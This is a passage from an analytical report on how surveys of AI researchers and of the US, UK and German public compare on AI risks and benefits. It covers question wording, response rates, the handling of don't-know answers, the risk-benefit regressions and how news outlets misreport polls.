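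The two polls that asked what is *likely* differ by almost as much, 53% against 27%. They were about seven months apart, and The Argument polled registered voters instead of all adults. "Destroy humanity" may also be read more loosely than "go extinct", since it could include ruining what makes life worth living. Only a split-ballot experiment could show how much of the difference comes from that wording.

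Other polls that seem to be about the same fear measure something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but that harm could be as limited as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI's dangers, reported that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity *if developed without proper safeguards*. A person who expects excellent safeguards could agree with that without being worried.

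### From "concerned" to "believe there is a risk"

News reports often present poll answers as a different kind of judgement from the one people were asked to make. Politico asked how large a risk is, but *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported the answers as fear. The 63% behind that headline included 26 points from people who called the risk "moderate". In spring, YouGov let people select words for their feelings about advances in AI, and 23% selected "scared" while 54% selected "cautious".

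The 25% who "don't care" in Jain's headline are voters who think extinction from AI is likely but didn't name AI among their two most important issues. A voter who chose health care and the cost of living would therefore count as not caring. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) covered Quinnipiac's March poll, in which 55% expected more harm than good from AI. The headline doesn't match that result, because people who expect some harm but more good aren't in the 55%. The article also calls the rise from 44% to 55% an 11% increase, when it is an increase of 11 percentage points, or 25%.

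Roser's article makes a subtler change. It reports Quinnipiac's result that 73% are concerned about a threat to human survival, then concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk of such a threat.

This inference is fair in its weakest sense. Anyone who thought the threat impossible could answer "not concerned at all", and 11% of respondents chose that answer. Some people may say "somewhat concerned" to be polite to an interviewer, but most who say it presumably think there is something to be concerned about.

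The 73% figure isn't a good estimate of how many people hold the weak belief that there is some risk. Another 14% told Quinnipiac that they were "not so concerned", and many of them may think the risk exists but is small. Counting them all would bring the figure to 87%. Rethink Priorities earlier estimated that 13% of US adults would give extinction from AI no chance at all, which also leaves 87%. The match is partly luck, since the polls were three years apart and asked different things, but it suggests that 73% is too low.

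Three-quarters is too high an estimate of how many Americans believe anything stronger than that there is a risk. In Politico's poll, 37% called the risk "significant" or "almost certain", and 27% of voters polled by The Argument thought extinction likely. Roser's sentence is defensible, but it misleads readers who take "believe there is a risk" to mean that three-quarters of Americans expect a serious chance of extinction.

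For the same reason, the 73% is consistent with researchers' answers. Anyone who gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction or disempowerment, as the median researcher in the 2023 ESPAI did, also believes there is a risk. Quinnipiac's question doesn't specify who or what would be to blame. When the same poll asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

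The September polls also differ on policy. Politico offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, and 48% chose to pause. Quinnipiac gave four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. Presumably, many people who would prefer to slow AI down choose a pause when the only other option is to continue. The AI Policy Institute found a similar effect within one sample, in which 57% preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred a ban to allowing them with safety requirements.

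### Eight pairs of questions

The two tables below are this report's own comparison of eight expert questions with the closest questions in 2026 polls of the US public, the polls a journalist would probably use today. The expert results come from ESPAI in 2023 and Pew's 2024 survey of experts. A public question qualified only if its exact wording was known, which excluded Politico's poll because press accounts paraphrase it. The eight pairs are a selection, so the counts don't apply to surveys of AI in general.

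| Pair | Experts' question and result | Public's question and result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI advances: median 5% | Concern that AI will end the human race (YouGov): 45% |
| 2 | Probability of the same from inability to control AI: median 10% | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac): 73% |
| 3 | Long-run outcomes of very advanced AI: 68% think good likelier than bad | Effects of AI on society (YouGov): 31% positive |
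| 4 | Concern that the spread of false information deserves: 86% substantial or extreme | Concern about misleading deepfakes (YouGov): 81% somewhat or very |
| 5 | Concern that dangerous groups' use of AI to make powerful tools deserves: 73% substantial or extreme | Concern about harmful weapons (YouGov): 72% somewhat or very |
| 6 | Impact on the US over 20 years: 56% positive | Impact on the US over 10 years (Annenberg): 18% positive |
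| 7 | More or fewer jobs over 20 years: 39% fewer | The same question (Pew): 71% fewer |
| 8 | More excited or more concerned: 47% more excited | The same question (Pew): 9% more excited |

In the coding table, "same" means the two questions match on that feature. Otherwise, the experts' version comes before the slash and the public's after it. "Definition" covers only what the question itself contains.

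| Pair | Judgement | Outcome | Cause | Time horizon | Definition of AI | Answer format | Middle and "not sure" options | Fieldwork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Likelihood / worry | Extinction or disempowerment / extinction | Same | Same (none) | Same (none) | Percentage / four-step scale | Neither / "not sure" | 2023 / 2026 |
| 2 | Likelihood / worry | Extinction or disempowerment / threat to survival | Loss of control / any | Same (none) | Same (none) | Percentage / four-step scale | Same (neither) | 2023 / 2026 |
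| 3 | Likelihood / net evaluation | Humanity's future / society | Machines that outperform all workers / any AI | Long run / none | Given / none | 100 points to divide / one choice | Middle / both | 2023 / 2026 |
| 4 | Concern deserved / concern felt | False information / deepfakes | Same | 30 years / none | Same (none) | Differently labelled steps | Neither / "not sure" | 2023 / 2026 |
| 5 | Concern deserved / concern felt | Powerful tools / weapons | Dangerous groups / any | 30 years / none | Same (none) | Differently labelled steps | Neither / "not sure" | 2023 / 2026 |
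| 6 | Same | Same | Same | 20 years / 10 years | Same (none) | Same | Same (both) | 2024 / 2026 |
| 7 | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same (none) | Same | Same (both) | 2024 / 2026 |
| 8 | Same | Same | Same | Same (none) | Same (none) | Same | Same (middle) | 2024 / 2026 |

None of the eight pairs match on every feature. The fieldwork date differs in all of them, by roughly two or three years. Judgement, outcome and answer format each differ in five pairs, time horizon and the middle or "not sure" options each differ in four, and cause differs in three. The definition of AI differs in only one, but that count is probably too low, because pollsters can define AI earlier in the interview. Quinnipiac did so in March, describing AI as technology that lets computers do human tasks such as creating text and making decisions.

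All five ESPAI questions differ from the public questions they are paired with in judgement, outcome and answer format, while the three Pew questions match theirs in all these respects. Yahoo's 2025 question would have been closer to ESPAI's than either concern question, since it asked how likely AI is to destroy humanity, but its answers were phrases such as "somewhat likely" rather than percentages.

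A mismatch can also hide a disagreement. In pairs 4 and 5, the public figures are close to the expert figures only when they include people who were "somewhat concerned", which is surely a weaker answer than saying a scenario deserves "substantial concern". Counted that way, the figures for experts and the public are 86% and 81% on false information, and 73% and 72% on weapons. If only the "very concerned" count, YouGov's public figures fall to 63% and 44%, and the experts look much more worried than the public. The right comparison is probably somewhere in between, but the two sets of labels don't show where.

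Comparing answers to an identical question can still mislead if the two groups were surveyed at different times. Pair 7 shows a 32-point gap between experts and the public on whether AI will reduce the number of jobs. When Pew asked both groups that question in 2024, the gap was 25 points. The other 7 points come from a change in the public's answers over the next two years. Pair 7 uses the 2024 figure for experts, so it doesn't show whether their answers have changed too.

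## Lists of harms and open-ended answers

Many surveys ask people to choose from a list of harms, then rank the harms by how many people chose each one. The ranking depends heavily on what is on the list. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2023) asked 12,511 adults to tick the ways in which AI could harm their lives. The top three were the use of personal data without consent (72%), difficulty in telling whether news is fake (68%) and cybercrime (60%). *The tide is changing* (2023), from another UK government body, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, reported lost jobs, the erosion of human creativity and unfairness in society as the most notable worries about AI. None of these is in the ONS top three. The unit also found concern about hacking and data theft, but reported it separately as a worry about how organisations store data.

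People can't tick a harm that isn't on the list. Everyday harms lead the ONS survey's ranking, but human extinction wasn't an option, so we can't tell where it would have ranked. When pollsters asked about extinction directly, one in five people in the UK thought AI was likely to cause it, according to Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023).

Broad categories also collect more answers than narrow ones. Suppose 30 of 100 respondents worry most about criminals using AI, and 20 worry most about losing their jobs. If the list has one entry for crime, crime ranks first by 30 to 20. If it has separate entries for fraud, hacking and blackmail, and the 30 respondents divide evenly among them, job loss ranks first with 20 answers, against 10 for each type of crime, even though the respondents' worries are the same.

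A survey's results depend as much on the instruction as on the list of harms. "Tick all that apply" measures how many people accept that a harm could happen, while "name the one thing that worries you most" measures how many put it first. A harm that everybody ranks second would score 100% under the first instruction and 0% under the second.

### A survey with borrowed questions

The UCL survey of AI researchers shows all of these effects because it gave the same people both kinds of instruction. O'Donovan and colleagues also borrowed several questions from surveys of the UK public, including the ONS survey. Jack Stilgoe, a member of the UCL team, had helped the ONS choose and design its questions.

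The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI-related papers on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. It emailed a random sample of 99,516 and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. This group is wider than the one ESPAI surveyed, which was made up of people who had published in six leading venues, because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

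Two response rates for this survey are in circulation. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, while AI Impacts gives 4%. Both divide by the same 99,516 invitations, but they count different people:

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Remained in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The team kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. It dropped 1,058 completed surveys, a fifth of the total, presumably for lack of consent, though that is a surprisingly large number of people to finish a survey without consenting to it.

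AI Impacts compares the 4% with ESPAI's 15%, which isn't an equivalent rate. The 15% includes everyone who answered at least one ESPAI question, so the closest UCL figure is the 7.6%. Counting only people who finished, the rates are 14% for ESPAI and 5.3% for UCL. ESPAI's response rate was higher either way, but by a factor of two or two and a half rather than nearly four. ESPAI also paid its respondents, unlike UCL.

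### The same three harms

Researchers were far more positive about AI than the public. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) gives the full breakdown of the researchers' views. ONS asked the public about risks and benefits in 2023 and again in the weeks around the start of the UCL fieldwork (ONS, 2024).

| | More benefits | About equal | More risks | Don't know |
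| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, June–July 2024 | 54% | 33% | 9% | At most 4% |
| British public, July–October 2023 | 14% | 43% | 28% | 16% |
| British public, April–June 2024 | 15% | 46% | 27% | 12% |

O'Donovan and colleagues compare their 9% with the 28% from 2023. The different dates weaken the comparison, but the public's answers barely changed in between, so timing can't explain much of the gap.

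Nationality is harder to rule out. Only 11% of the researchers who named a country worked in the UK, and the survey was available only in English. The team found no substantial difference between UK-based researchers and the rest on any major issue, which is reassuring, though a UK-only figure would have been better.

The researchers also differ from the public demographically, since 71% have a PhD and 81% are men. In the 2024 ONS data, 24% of graduates saw more benefits than risks, against 12% of people without a degree, and men were more positive than women. Comparing the researchers with graduates instead of with everyone narrows the gap on "more benefits" from 39 points to 30, so education explains only some of the researchers' optimism.

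The choice of public poll makes a bigger difference than any of this. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) cites a survey from October 2023, within weeks of the ONS fieldwork, in which 48% of UK adults thought AI had more risks than benefits and 38% thought it had more benefits. That leaves 14% for every other answer, so presumably the pollster didn't offer "equal", which 43% chose in the ONS survey. Since a third of the researchers also chose a middle answer, the ONS survey is the right comparison. Using the other poll would make the public appear five times as likely as researchers to see more risks, instead of three times.

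When it came to particular harms, the two groups agreed much more. Their top three were the same, although in a different order:

| Harm | Public, ticked on a list (2023) | Researchers, ticked on a list (2024) | Researchers, named as their one worry (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake news and misinformation | 68% | 77% | 8.8% |
| Personal data used without consent | 72% | 65% | 4.0% (coded "privacy") |
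| Cybercrime | 60% | 59% | At most 2.1% (coded "security" or "fraud") |

O'Donovan and colleagues call this a "relative consensus" on harms and contrast it with an "optimism gap" on benefits. The list had at least seven harms, which allows at least 35 possible sets of three, so the match is unlikely to be chance alone. In June 2026, the public's top three harms were still the same, and were now in the order the researchers had given two years earlier (ONS 2026).

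### Your life and people's lives

UCL slightly changed the question it borrowed from ONS. ONS asked the public how AI could affect "your life", while UCL asked researchers how it could affect "people's lives". The change was sensible, since the UCL team wanted researchers' views on society and not on their own prospects, but it means the two groups answered different questions.

Differences in question wording probably matter most for the optimism gap. Fewer than 1% of researchers said they didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. O'Donovan and colleagues compare this with 36% of the public, but those people had said AI couldn't have a positive impact on *their own* lives. When ONS asked them why, a strong theme was that AI had little to do with how they lived. One retired respondent, for example, doubted AI would be of much use to them. Among people aged 70 and over,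 57% saw no possible benefit to themselves. Someone who sees no personal benefit can still expect AI to help find new medicines for other people.

The difference in wording between "your life" and "people's lives" also affects the list of harms. Pensioners asked about "your life" have no job to lose. In June 2026, 47% of adults under 30 told ONS that AI could put their job at risk, compared with 4% of those aged 70 and over. The public therefore ranked job losses lower than they would have if asked about "people's lives", as the researchers were. The wording should matter less for the three harms that both groups ranked highest, because these can happen to almost anyone with a phone and a bank account.

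Another borrowed question has a more serious problem with dates. UCL found that researchers cared less than the public about AI systems explaining their decisions. The public figures come from the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), whose fieldwork began two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers answered in 2024, when chatbots were widely used.

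### One worry each

UCL also asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The results are in the third column of the table above. Each person could give only one answer, so misinformation was bound to fall, and it went from 77% to 8.8%. On the list, misinformation led cybercrime by about 1.3 to 1, but in the open answers it led the two codes closest to cybercrime by at least 4 to 1. Some answers about cybercrime were probably counted in a broader category, "malicious use", which came top with 10.6%.

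Answers that the team coded as existential risk were less common, but this was the result that attracted attention. They came from about 126 of the 3,718 people who wrote something, or 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks in work on AI safety.

The 3% figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. One researcher went through 10% of them and drafted 65 categories, which the team refined to 51, including one for irrelevant answers and one for answers that fitted nowhere else. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the published shares add up to about 137%. Writing for the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, the main coder acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories, and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

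Those worries went into separate codes:

| Code | Share of answers | The team's description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Ensuring that AI fits human values or stays under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning due to automation |

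Together, these four codes cover between 4.0% of answers, if they overlapped as much as possible, and 10.4%, if no answer got more than one of them. The higher figure would rank them second, just behind malicious use, whereas existential risk alone ranked sixteenth.

The 10.4% is an upper limit, and the true share is probably lower. The sample answer for "alignment and control" is about using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with our interests, which could describe a bank's lending software. The sample answer for "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which barely expresses a worry. A fair comparison would also merge the codes for other related worries. The team calculates that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so worries about how people use AI are still far more common than worries about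 losing control of it.

The main finding therefore holds. However one draws the categories, about nine in ten of these researchers put another worry first. But the exact figure of "only 3%" depends on which categories are used.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The open question is poor evidence for that, because people can expect superintelligence and still worry more about what criminals will do next year. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Only 5% of those who agreed named existential risk, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

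### Why 3.4% and 5% can both be right

The median researcher in the 2023 ESPAI gave AI a 5% chance of causing extinction or similar disempowerment. The UCL result doesn't refute that number, because a median probability doesn't show how many people worry about extinction most. If all the researchers who gave 5% or more were more troubled by misinformation, none of them would name extinction. The UCL team does, however, object to how ESPAI framed its questions.

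ESPAI respondents put false information at the top when asked how much concern various scenarios deserved. The two surveys were a year apart and reached different people, but in both, misinformation drew more concern than most other harms.

A harm that few people name in an open question may still concern many of them. Privacy drew 4.0% of the open answers, only slightly more than existential risk, yet 65% of the same researchers had ticked the misuse of personal data on the list. Extinction was not on the list, so it is unknown how many of them would have ticked it.

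The 3.4% is good evidence that extinction isn't at the front of most researchers' minds, because the open question doesn't mention extinction, as a question about its probability must. It is still weak evidence about the probability they would give it. The better argument for seeing a conflict is that a 5% chance that everyone dies is so much worse than a flood of fake news that people who believed in it ought to put it first. Since so few do, perhaps they don't believe their own numbers. But people often worry more about what is near and likely than about what is remote and terrible. Most drivers, for example, know that a crash could kill them but worry about being late on the way to work.

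### Leaving out the don't-knows

Answer options can also create a gap between two groups that hold similar views. UCL asked researchers which text and images AI companies should be allowed to train their models on. The strictest option allowed training only with the creator's explicit permission, and 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers chose it. When the polling firm Public First surveyed the UK public in 2023, 37% chose it. Academics therefore seem 10 points stricter than the public.

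But O'Donovan and colleagues also report that 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Leaving those people out gives:

Public: 37 ÷ (100 − 25) = 49.3%

Academic researchers: 47 ÷ (100 − 5) = 49.5%

The gap vanishes among people who gave an opinion. Applying that result to the two groups as a whole assumes that the people who said "don't know" would have split the same way as everyone else if they had been forced to choose. Without that assumption, support for explicit permission could be anywhere from 37% to 62% among the public and from 47% to 52% among academics, so academics could be anywhere from 15 points more lenient than the public to 15 points stricter.

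The inputs are also slightly uncertain. The three substantive answers in Public First's figures are 20%, 21% and 37%, which leaves about 22%, not 25%. Using 22% lowers the public's figure to 47.4%, about two points below the academics'. The 5% is for all the researchers, and the share among academics alone may differ a little.

Some evidence suggests that undecided people don't split evenly when they make up their minds. Between the 2023 and spring 2024 ONS surveys, the share of the public who didn't know whether AI had more risks or benefits fell by 4 points, but the share seeing more risks didn't rise. By June 2026, "don't know" had fallen by another 7 points, to 5%, while "more risks" had risen by 11 points, to 38%. "More benefits" was down slightly, at 13%. This isn't a clean test, because other people must also have changed their minds in those years, and ONS had revised the definition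 of AI that it showed respondents.

Leaving out the don't-knows can also widen the gap between the public and researchers. In 2023, 28% of the public saw more risks than benefits. Excluding the don't-knows raises that share to 33% but leaves the researchers at about 9%, so the gap grows from 19 points to roughly 24.

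## Attitude surveys that question both groups

Studies designed to ask experts and the public the same questions give the best evidence that their attitudes differ. The two most detailed, one American and one German, found that experts were more positive about AI than the public, and that the two groups disagreed more about its benefits than about its harms.

### Pew's paired survey

McClain and colleagues surveyed 5,410 US adults during one week of August 2024, and 1,013 US-based experts between mid-August and the end of October. The adults came from Pew's randomly recruited panel. The experts came from conferences that included NeurIPS, trade shows, and a summit on AI and democracy.

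Pew published a topline for each group, listing the questions and the share of people who chose each answer. All but one of the experts' questions appear word for word in the public's topline. The exception is a question about how often people interact with AI. Pew asked the public about themselves, and 27% said several times a day or more. It asked the experts about "people in the U.S.", and 79% gave that answer. Because the wording differs, the two results can't be compared as answers to the same question.

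The table shows six of the identical questions put to both groups. Each gap is the experts' figure minus the public's, first for all respondents and then without those who chose "not sure".

| Answer | Experts | Public | Middle answer (experts / public) | "Not sure" (experts / public) | Gap | Gap without "not sure" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 56% | 17% | 23% / 33% | 6% / 16% | +39 | +39 |
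| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% | 38% / 38% | Not offered | −36 | −36 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% | Not offered | 9% / 33% | +52 | +48 |
| AI's impact on elections will be negative | 61% | 50% | 18% / 17% | 9% / 23% | +11 | +2 |
| I'd like more control over AI in my life | 57% | 55% | Not offered | 4% / 26% | +2 | −15 |
| The government won't go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% | Not offered | 16% / 21% | −2 | −7 |

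The first two gaps don't depend on how unsure people are counted. Leaving them out doesn't change the gap on AI's overall impact, and the question about excitement had no "not sure" option. On that question, 38% of each group chose "equally concerned and excited", so the groups differ only in how the rest split between more concerned and more excited.

The public and experts agree less about personal control than it first appears. A quarter of the public weren't sure how much control they wanted, compared with 4% of experts. Experts were twice as likely to be comfortable with the control they had (38% against 19%). Among people with an opinion, 74% of the public and 59% of experts wanted more control.

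Experts and the public agree more about AI's effect on elections than the raw percentages indicate. Only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive impact, and the 11-point gap in negative answers nearly disappears when unsure respondents are excluded. Excluding them assumes that they would have split like everyone else, which may not be true.

Both groups were far more worried about too little regulation than too much, however the unsure respondents are counted. The toplines are a safer source for these figures than the report's text, which at one point swaps the two groups' "not sure" figures.

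Pew also asked how concerned people were about seven problems. Among experts, 70% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public. For biased decisions, the figure was 55% in both groups. For AI weakening the connection between people, it was 37% of experts and 57% of the public. So even with one answer scale, the gap ranged from 4 points higher among experts, for inaccurate information, to 31 points higher among the public, for job loss.

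The gap on likelihood varies just as much. In Pew's surveys, 20% of experts and 35% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI will cause "major harm to humans" within 20 years. On whether AI will make humans more productive, the figures were 74% of experts and 17% of the public. That 57-point gap is the largest on any of Pew's questions about what AI will do.

Wiblin, summarizing a 2025 interview with Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, calls the gap between the public and AI insiders "night and day". Their answers do differ that sharply on productivity, but not on misinformation or elections.

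### Jobs in general and jobs in particular

Pew's questions about ten occupations suggest that the 25-point gap between experts and the public on whether AI will lead to fewer jobs comes mostly from something other than disagreement about how many jobs AI will destroy.

| Share expecting fewer jobs for… | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
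| Journalists | 60% | 59% |
| Factory workers | 60% | 67% |
| Software engineers | 50% | 48% |
| Lawyers | 38% | 23% |
| Musicians | 35% | 45% |
| Teachers | 31% | 43% |
| Mental health therapists | 27% | 29% |
| Medical doctors | 18% | 28% |
| Average of the ten | 45% | 45% |

The averages are the same to the nearest point. When unsure respondents are excluded, the public is 7 points more pessimistic than the experts, but the gap on the general question is 33 points.

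The most likely explanation is that experts expect AI to create jobs as well as destroy them. On the general question, 19% of experts expected more jobs and 33% expected little difference, compared with 5% and 14% of the public. Pew's ten occupations aren't a representative sample of the labour market, so the equal averages are partly luck, but they still make it hard to argue that experts overlook job losses.

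The largest gap in the table probably comes from different beliefs about what AI can do. Among experts, 51% thought today's AI would drive someone somewhere better than a professional driver would, compared with 19% of the public.

### Seventy-one scenarios

The German study *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) covers many more outcomes with far fewer experts. Each participant saw 15 statements, chosen at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years, such as "creates many jobs" or "destroys humanity". They rated how likely each outcome was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true. The team dropped a fifth rating, of risk to society, because it correlated so closely with personal risk.

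The journal *AI & Society* published the study, *Charting the AI perception gap*, in April 2026. But the team had collected the data in early 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, according to Petrova's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (2026).

The abstract of the 2025 version lists a public sample of 1,110, but the team recruited 1,354 people and excluded 254, which leaves 1,100. The team found the 119 experts through its own contacts, published email addresses and forwarded invitations.

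Participants answered on six-point scales, which the team converted to run from −100 to +100, with zero as the midpoint. The scores are not probabilities or shares of people.

| Average rating | Experts | Public | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 | +12.5 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 | −15.4 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 | +20.5 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 | +15.7 |

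Even the experts' average for overall value is negative, but that depends on which statements were on the list. A list with more statements about medicine and fewer about surveillance would have raised both groups' scores. The gaps between the groups are more informative, as Brauner and colleagues point out, but a different list would change them too.

The two groups ranked the scenarios similarly. The correlation between the experts' and the public's average ratings was 0.86 for value and 0.73 for likelihood, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The experts used more of the scale, which the team takes as a sign of more nuanced views.

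Careless answers from the public could produce the same pattern, because random answers pull averages towards the middle of the scale. The public gave AI destroying humanity an average value of −43, while the experts gave it −81. It is more likely that some of the public rushed through the 75 ratings, for which they were paid about one euro, than that German adults are only half as opposed to the end of humanity as the experts are. The text of the 2025 version makes this harder to notice, because it describes the public as more negative about this scenario when the results show the opposite.

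The ratings for jobs fit the explanation suggested by Pew's data. Experts rated "destroys many jobs" as more likely than the public did (57 versus 46), but they also rated "creates many jobs" as far more likely (16 versus −31).

### Whether the groups weigh risk differently

The team also asked how people combine risk and benefit into an overall judgement. For each participant it averaged the ratings of risk, benefit and value, then fitted a regression, an equation that predicts value from the other two. With the constants converted to the −100 to +100 scale, the equations are:

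Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

If two experts see equal benefit in AI but one rates its risk 50 points higher, the equation predicts that the more worried expert will rate AI about 10 points lower overall. For two members of the public, the predicted difference is about 18 points. Benefit counts about 3.2 times as much as risk in experts' overall ratings and about 1.9 times as much in the public's.

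According to Petrova, this shows that high risk barely affects an expert's enthusiasm when the benefits are also high. The equation can't show that, because it gives risk the same weight whether the benefit is large or small.

As part of its evidence that the groups weigh risk differently, the team uses a third regression that combines both samples and adds a term for group membership. But that term only shows whether one group's ratings are higher after allowing for risk and benefit. To test whether the weights differ, the model would need terms that multiply group by risk and group by benefit. The separate equations allow a rough check. The two groups' weights on risk differ by about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Their weights on benefit differ by only about one standard error, which chance could easily explain.

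Different weights don't explain why experts are more positive, though. Putting the experts' average risk and benefit ratings into the public's equation gives:

−3.6 − (0.361 × 19.3) + (0.703 × 15.3) = 0.2

The experts' actual average was −4.0, and the public's was −19.7. If the public saw the same risks and benefits as the experts but weighed them in its own way, it would be slightly more positive than the experts. Putting the public's ratings into the experts' equation gives −20.1, close to the public's actual average. The groups differ because they see different amounts of risk and benefit, and the difference in perceived benefit accounts for roughly three-quarters of the effect with either set of weights.

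The finding about risk also depends on the unit of analysis. In an appendix, Brauner and colleagues average the ratings for each scenario instead of each person and fit the equations again. The weights on risk are then almost equal, at −0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public. So experts who see more risk than other experts don't rate AI much lower, but experts do give lower ratings to scenarios they find riskier, and the drop is about as large as the public's. Each expert average in this analysis comes from only about 25 people.

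### What one average score hides

If a survey scores AI's risk and benefit from 0 to 10 and subtracts one from the other, a researcher who gives 9 for both and a pensioner who gives 1 for both each get a net score of zero. Their scores match even though the researcher expects AI to transform the world for better and worse and the pensioner thinks it's a fad.

Pew's middle answer, "equally excited and concerned," is also ambiguous. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* notes that many people choose this answer when it is offered, which could reflect ambivalence or a balanced view. The 38% of experts and 38% of the public who chose it may have meant different things by it.

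Descriptions of a whole population can be just as ambiguous. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that US adults see both risks and benefits in AI. That would be true if every adult saw both, or if half saw only risks and half saw only benefits.

*Latent profile analysis* is a way to tell these cases apart. It assumes that the population is a mixture of a few hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. If r is a person's score for risk and b their score for benefit, the model describes the spread of answers as

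f(r, b) = π₁f₁(r, b) + π₂f₂(r, b) + … + πₖfₖ(r, b)

where each f describes the answers typical of one group and each π is that group's share of the population. A computer finds the patterns and shares that fit the data best, then estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group. The researchers choose the number of groups, usually by comparing how well different numbers fit, and give the groups names such as "high risk, high benefit". Bao, Krause and colleagues, in *Whose AI?*, had earlier used a related method to divide 2,700 US adults by the risks and benefits they saw.

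Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) applied profile analysis to 2,352 AI scientists and to members of the public. They placed 40.9% of the scientists and 21.2% of the public in the profile that sees both high risk and high benefit in AI. A survey that reports only a net score would count some of these scientists as neutral.

The exact percentages warrant some caution because "high" is relative to the other profiles in the analysis, and a different number of profiles would change the shares. But the other two studies had results in the same direction. In the German data, the correlation between a person's ratings of risk and benefit was −0.64 for the public and −0.30 for experts, so higher risk ratings went with lower benefit ratings much more consistently among the public.

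In Pew's data, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the US and 70% were highly concerned about inaccurate information, so at least 26% must have held both views. Among the public, the figures were 17% and 66%, so it is possible that no one held both.

### What identical wording leaves uncontrolled

Asking both groups the same questions removes differences caused by the questions themselves, but the groups still differ in many ways besides expertise. Pew weighted the public's answers to match US adults on age, sex, education and other characteristics. It left the experts' answers unweighted because nobody knows the make-up of the field. Even perfect weighting would only make each sample resemble its own population, without removing the differences between the two populations.

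| | Pew's experts | The German study's experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 74% | 78% |
| Age | 40% are under 30 | Median 36.5, against 51 for the public |
| Experience | 68% have under ten years in the field | Median of five years |
| Other features | 86% have postgraduate education; 40% are current students; 50% are Asian | 65% are from Germany; 52% didn't call themselves experts |

Men were more positive than women in both of Pew's groups. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI's impact on the US to be positive, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the public. Female experts were thus still more positive than men in the public. The gap between experts and the public is 41 points among men and 24 among women. These average about 33, so the higher proportion of men among the experts accounts for roughly 6 points of the overall 39-point gap.

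Ethnicity matters about as much as sex. English-speaking Asian adults were the most positive group in the public, at 31%. If the public had the same ethnic mix as the experts, its overall figure would rise from 17% to about 24%. This increase can't simply be added to the adjustment for sex, because the two may overlap. Age explains less of the gap, which is 36 points among people under 30.

Pew's published breakdowns of these answers don't include education, so its effect is harder to check. In the British data, education explained only some of the researchers' optimism.

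Experts also tend to earn their living from AI. Pew found that 63% of experts at private companies expected a positive impact, compared with 55% at universities. The academics' figure suggests that company pay isn't the main reason for the experts' optimism, although academics also need jobs and grants. When a survey asks whether AI will benefit "you", a machine-learning engineer and a call-centre worker could agree on everything about AI and still reasonably give opposite answers, because it may affect their incomes differently.

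Almost all of the experts Pew surveyed had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among users, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful. Comparing only people who use AI equally often might shrink the gap, but it would also remove part of what distinguishes experts from the public. People who already like AI are also more likely to make a career of it, so a single survey can't show whether expertise made the experts optimistic.

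Recruitment could have exaggerated the experts' optimism too. Pew paused its expert survey after a poor initial response, then rewrote the invitation to stress the topic's importance and offered $25, which may have changed who replied. But this bias is very unlikely to have created the whole gap. The people on Pew's email list would be no more positive than the public as a group only if at most about 11% of those who didn't complete the survey expected a positive impact, compared with 56% of those who did.

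In the German study, the experts answered in English and the public in German, so even the wording wasn't strictly identical.

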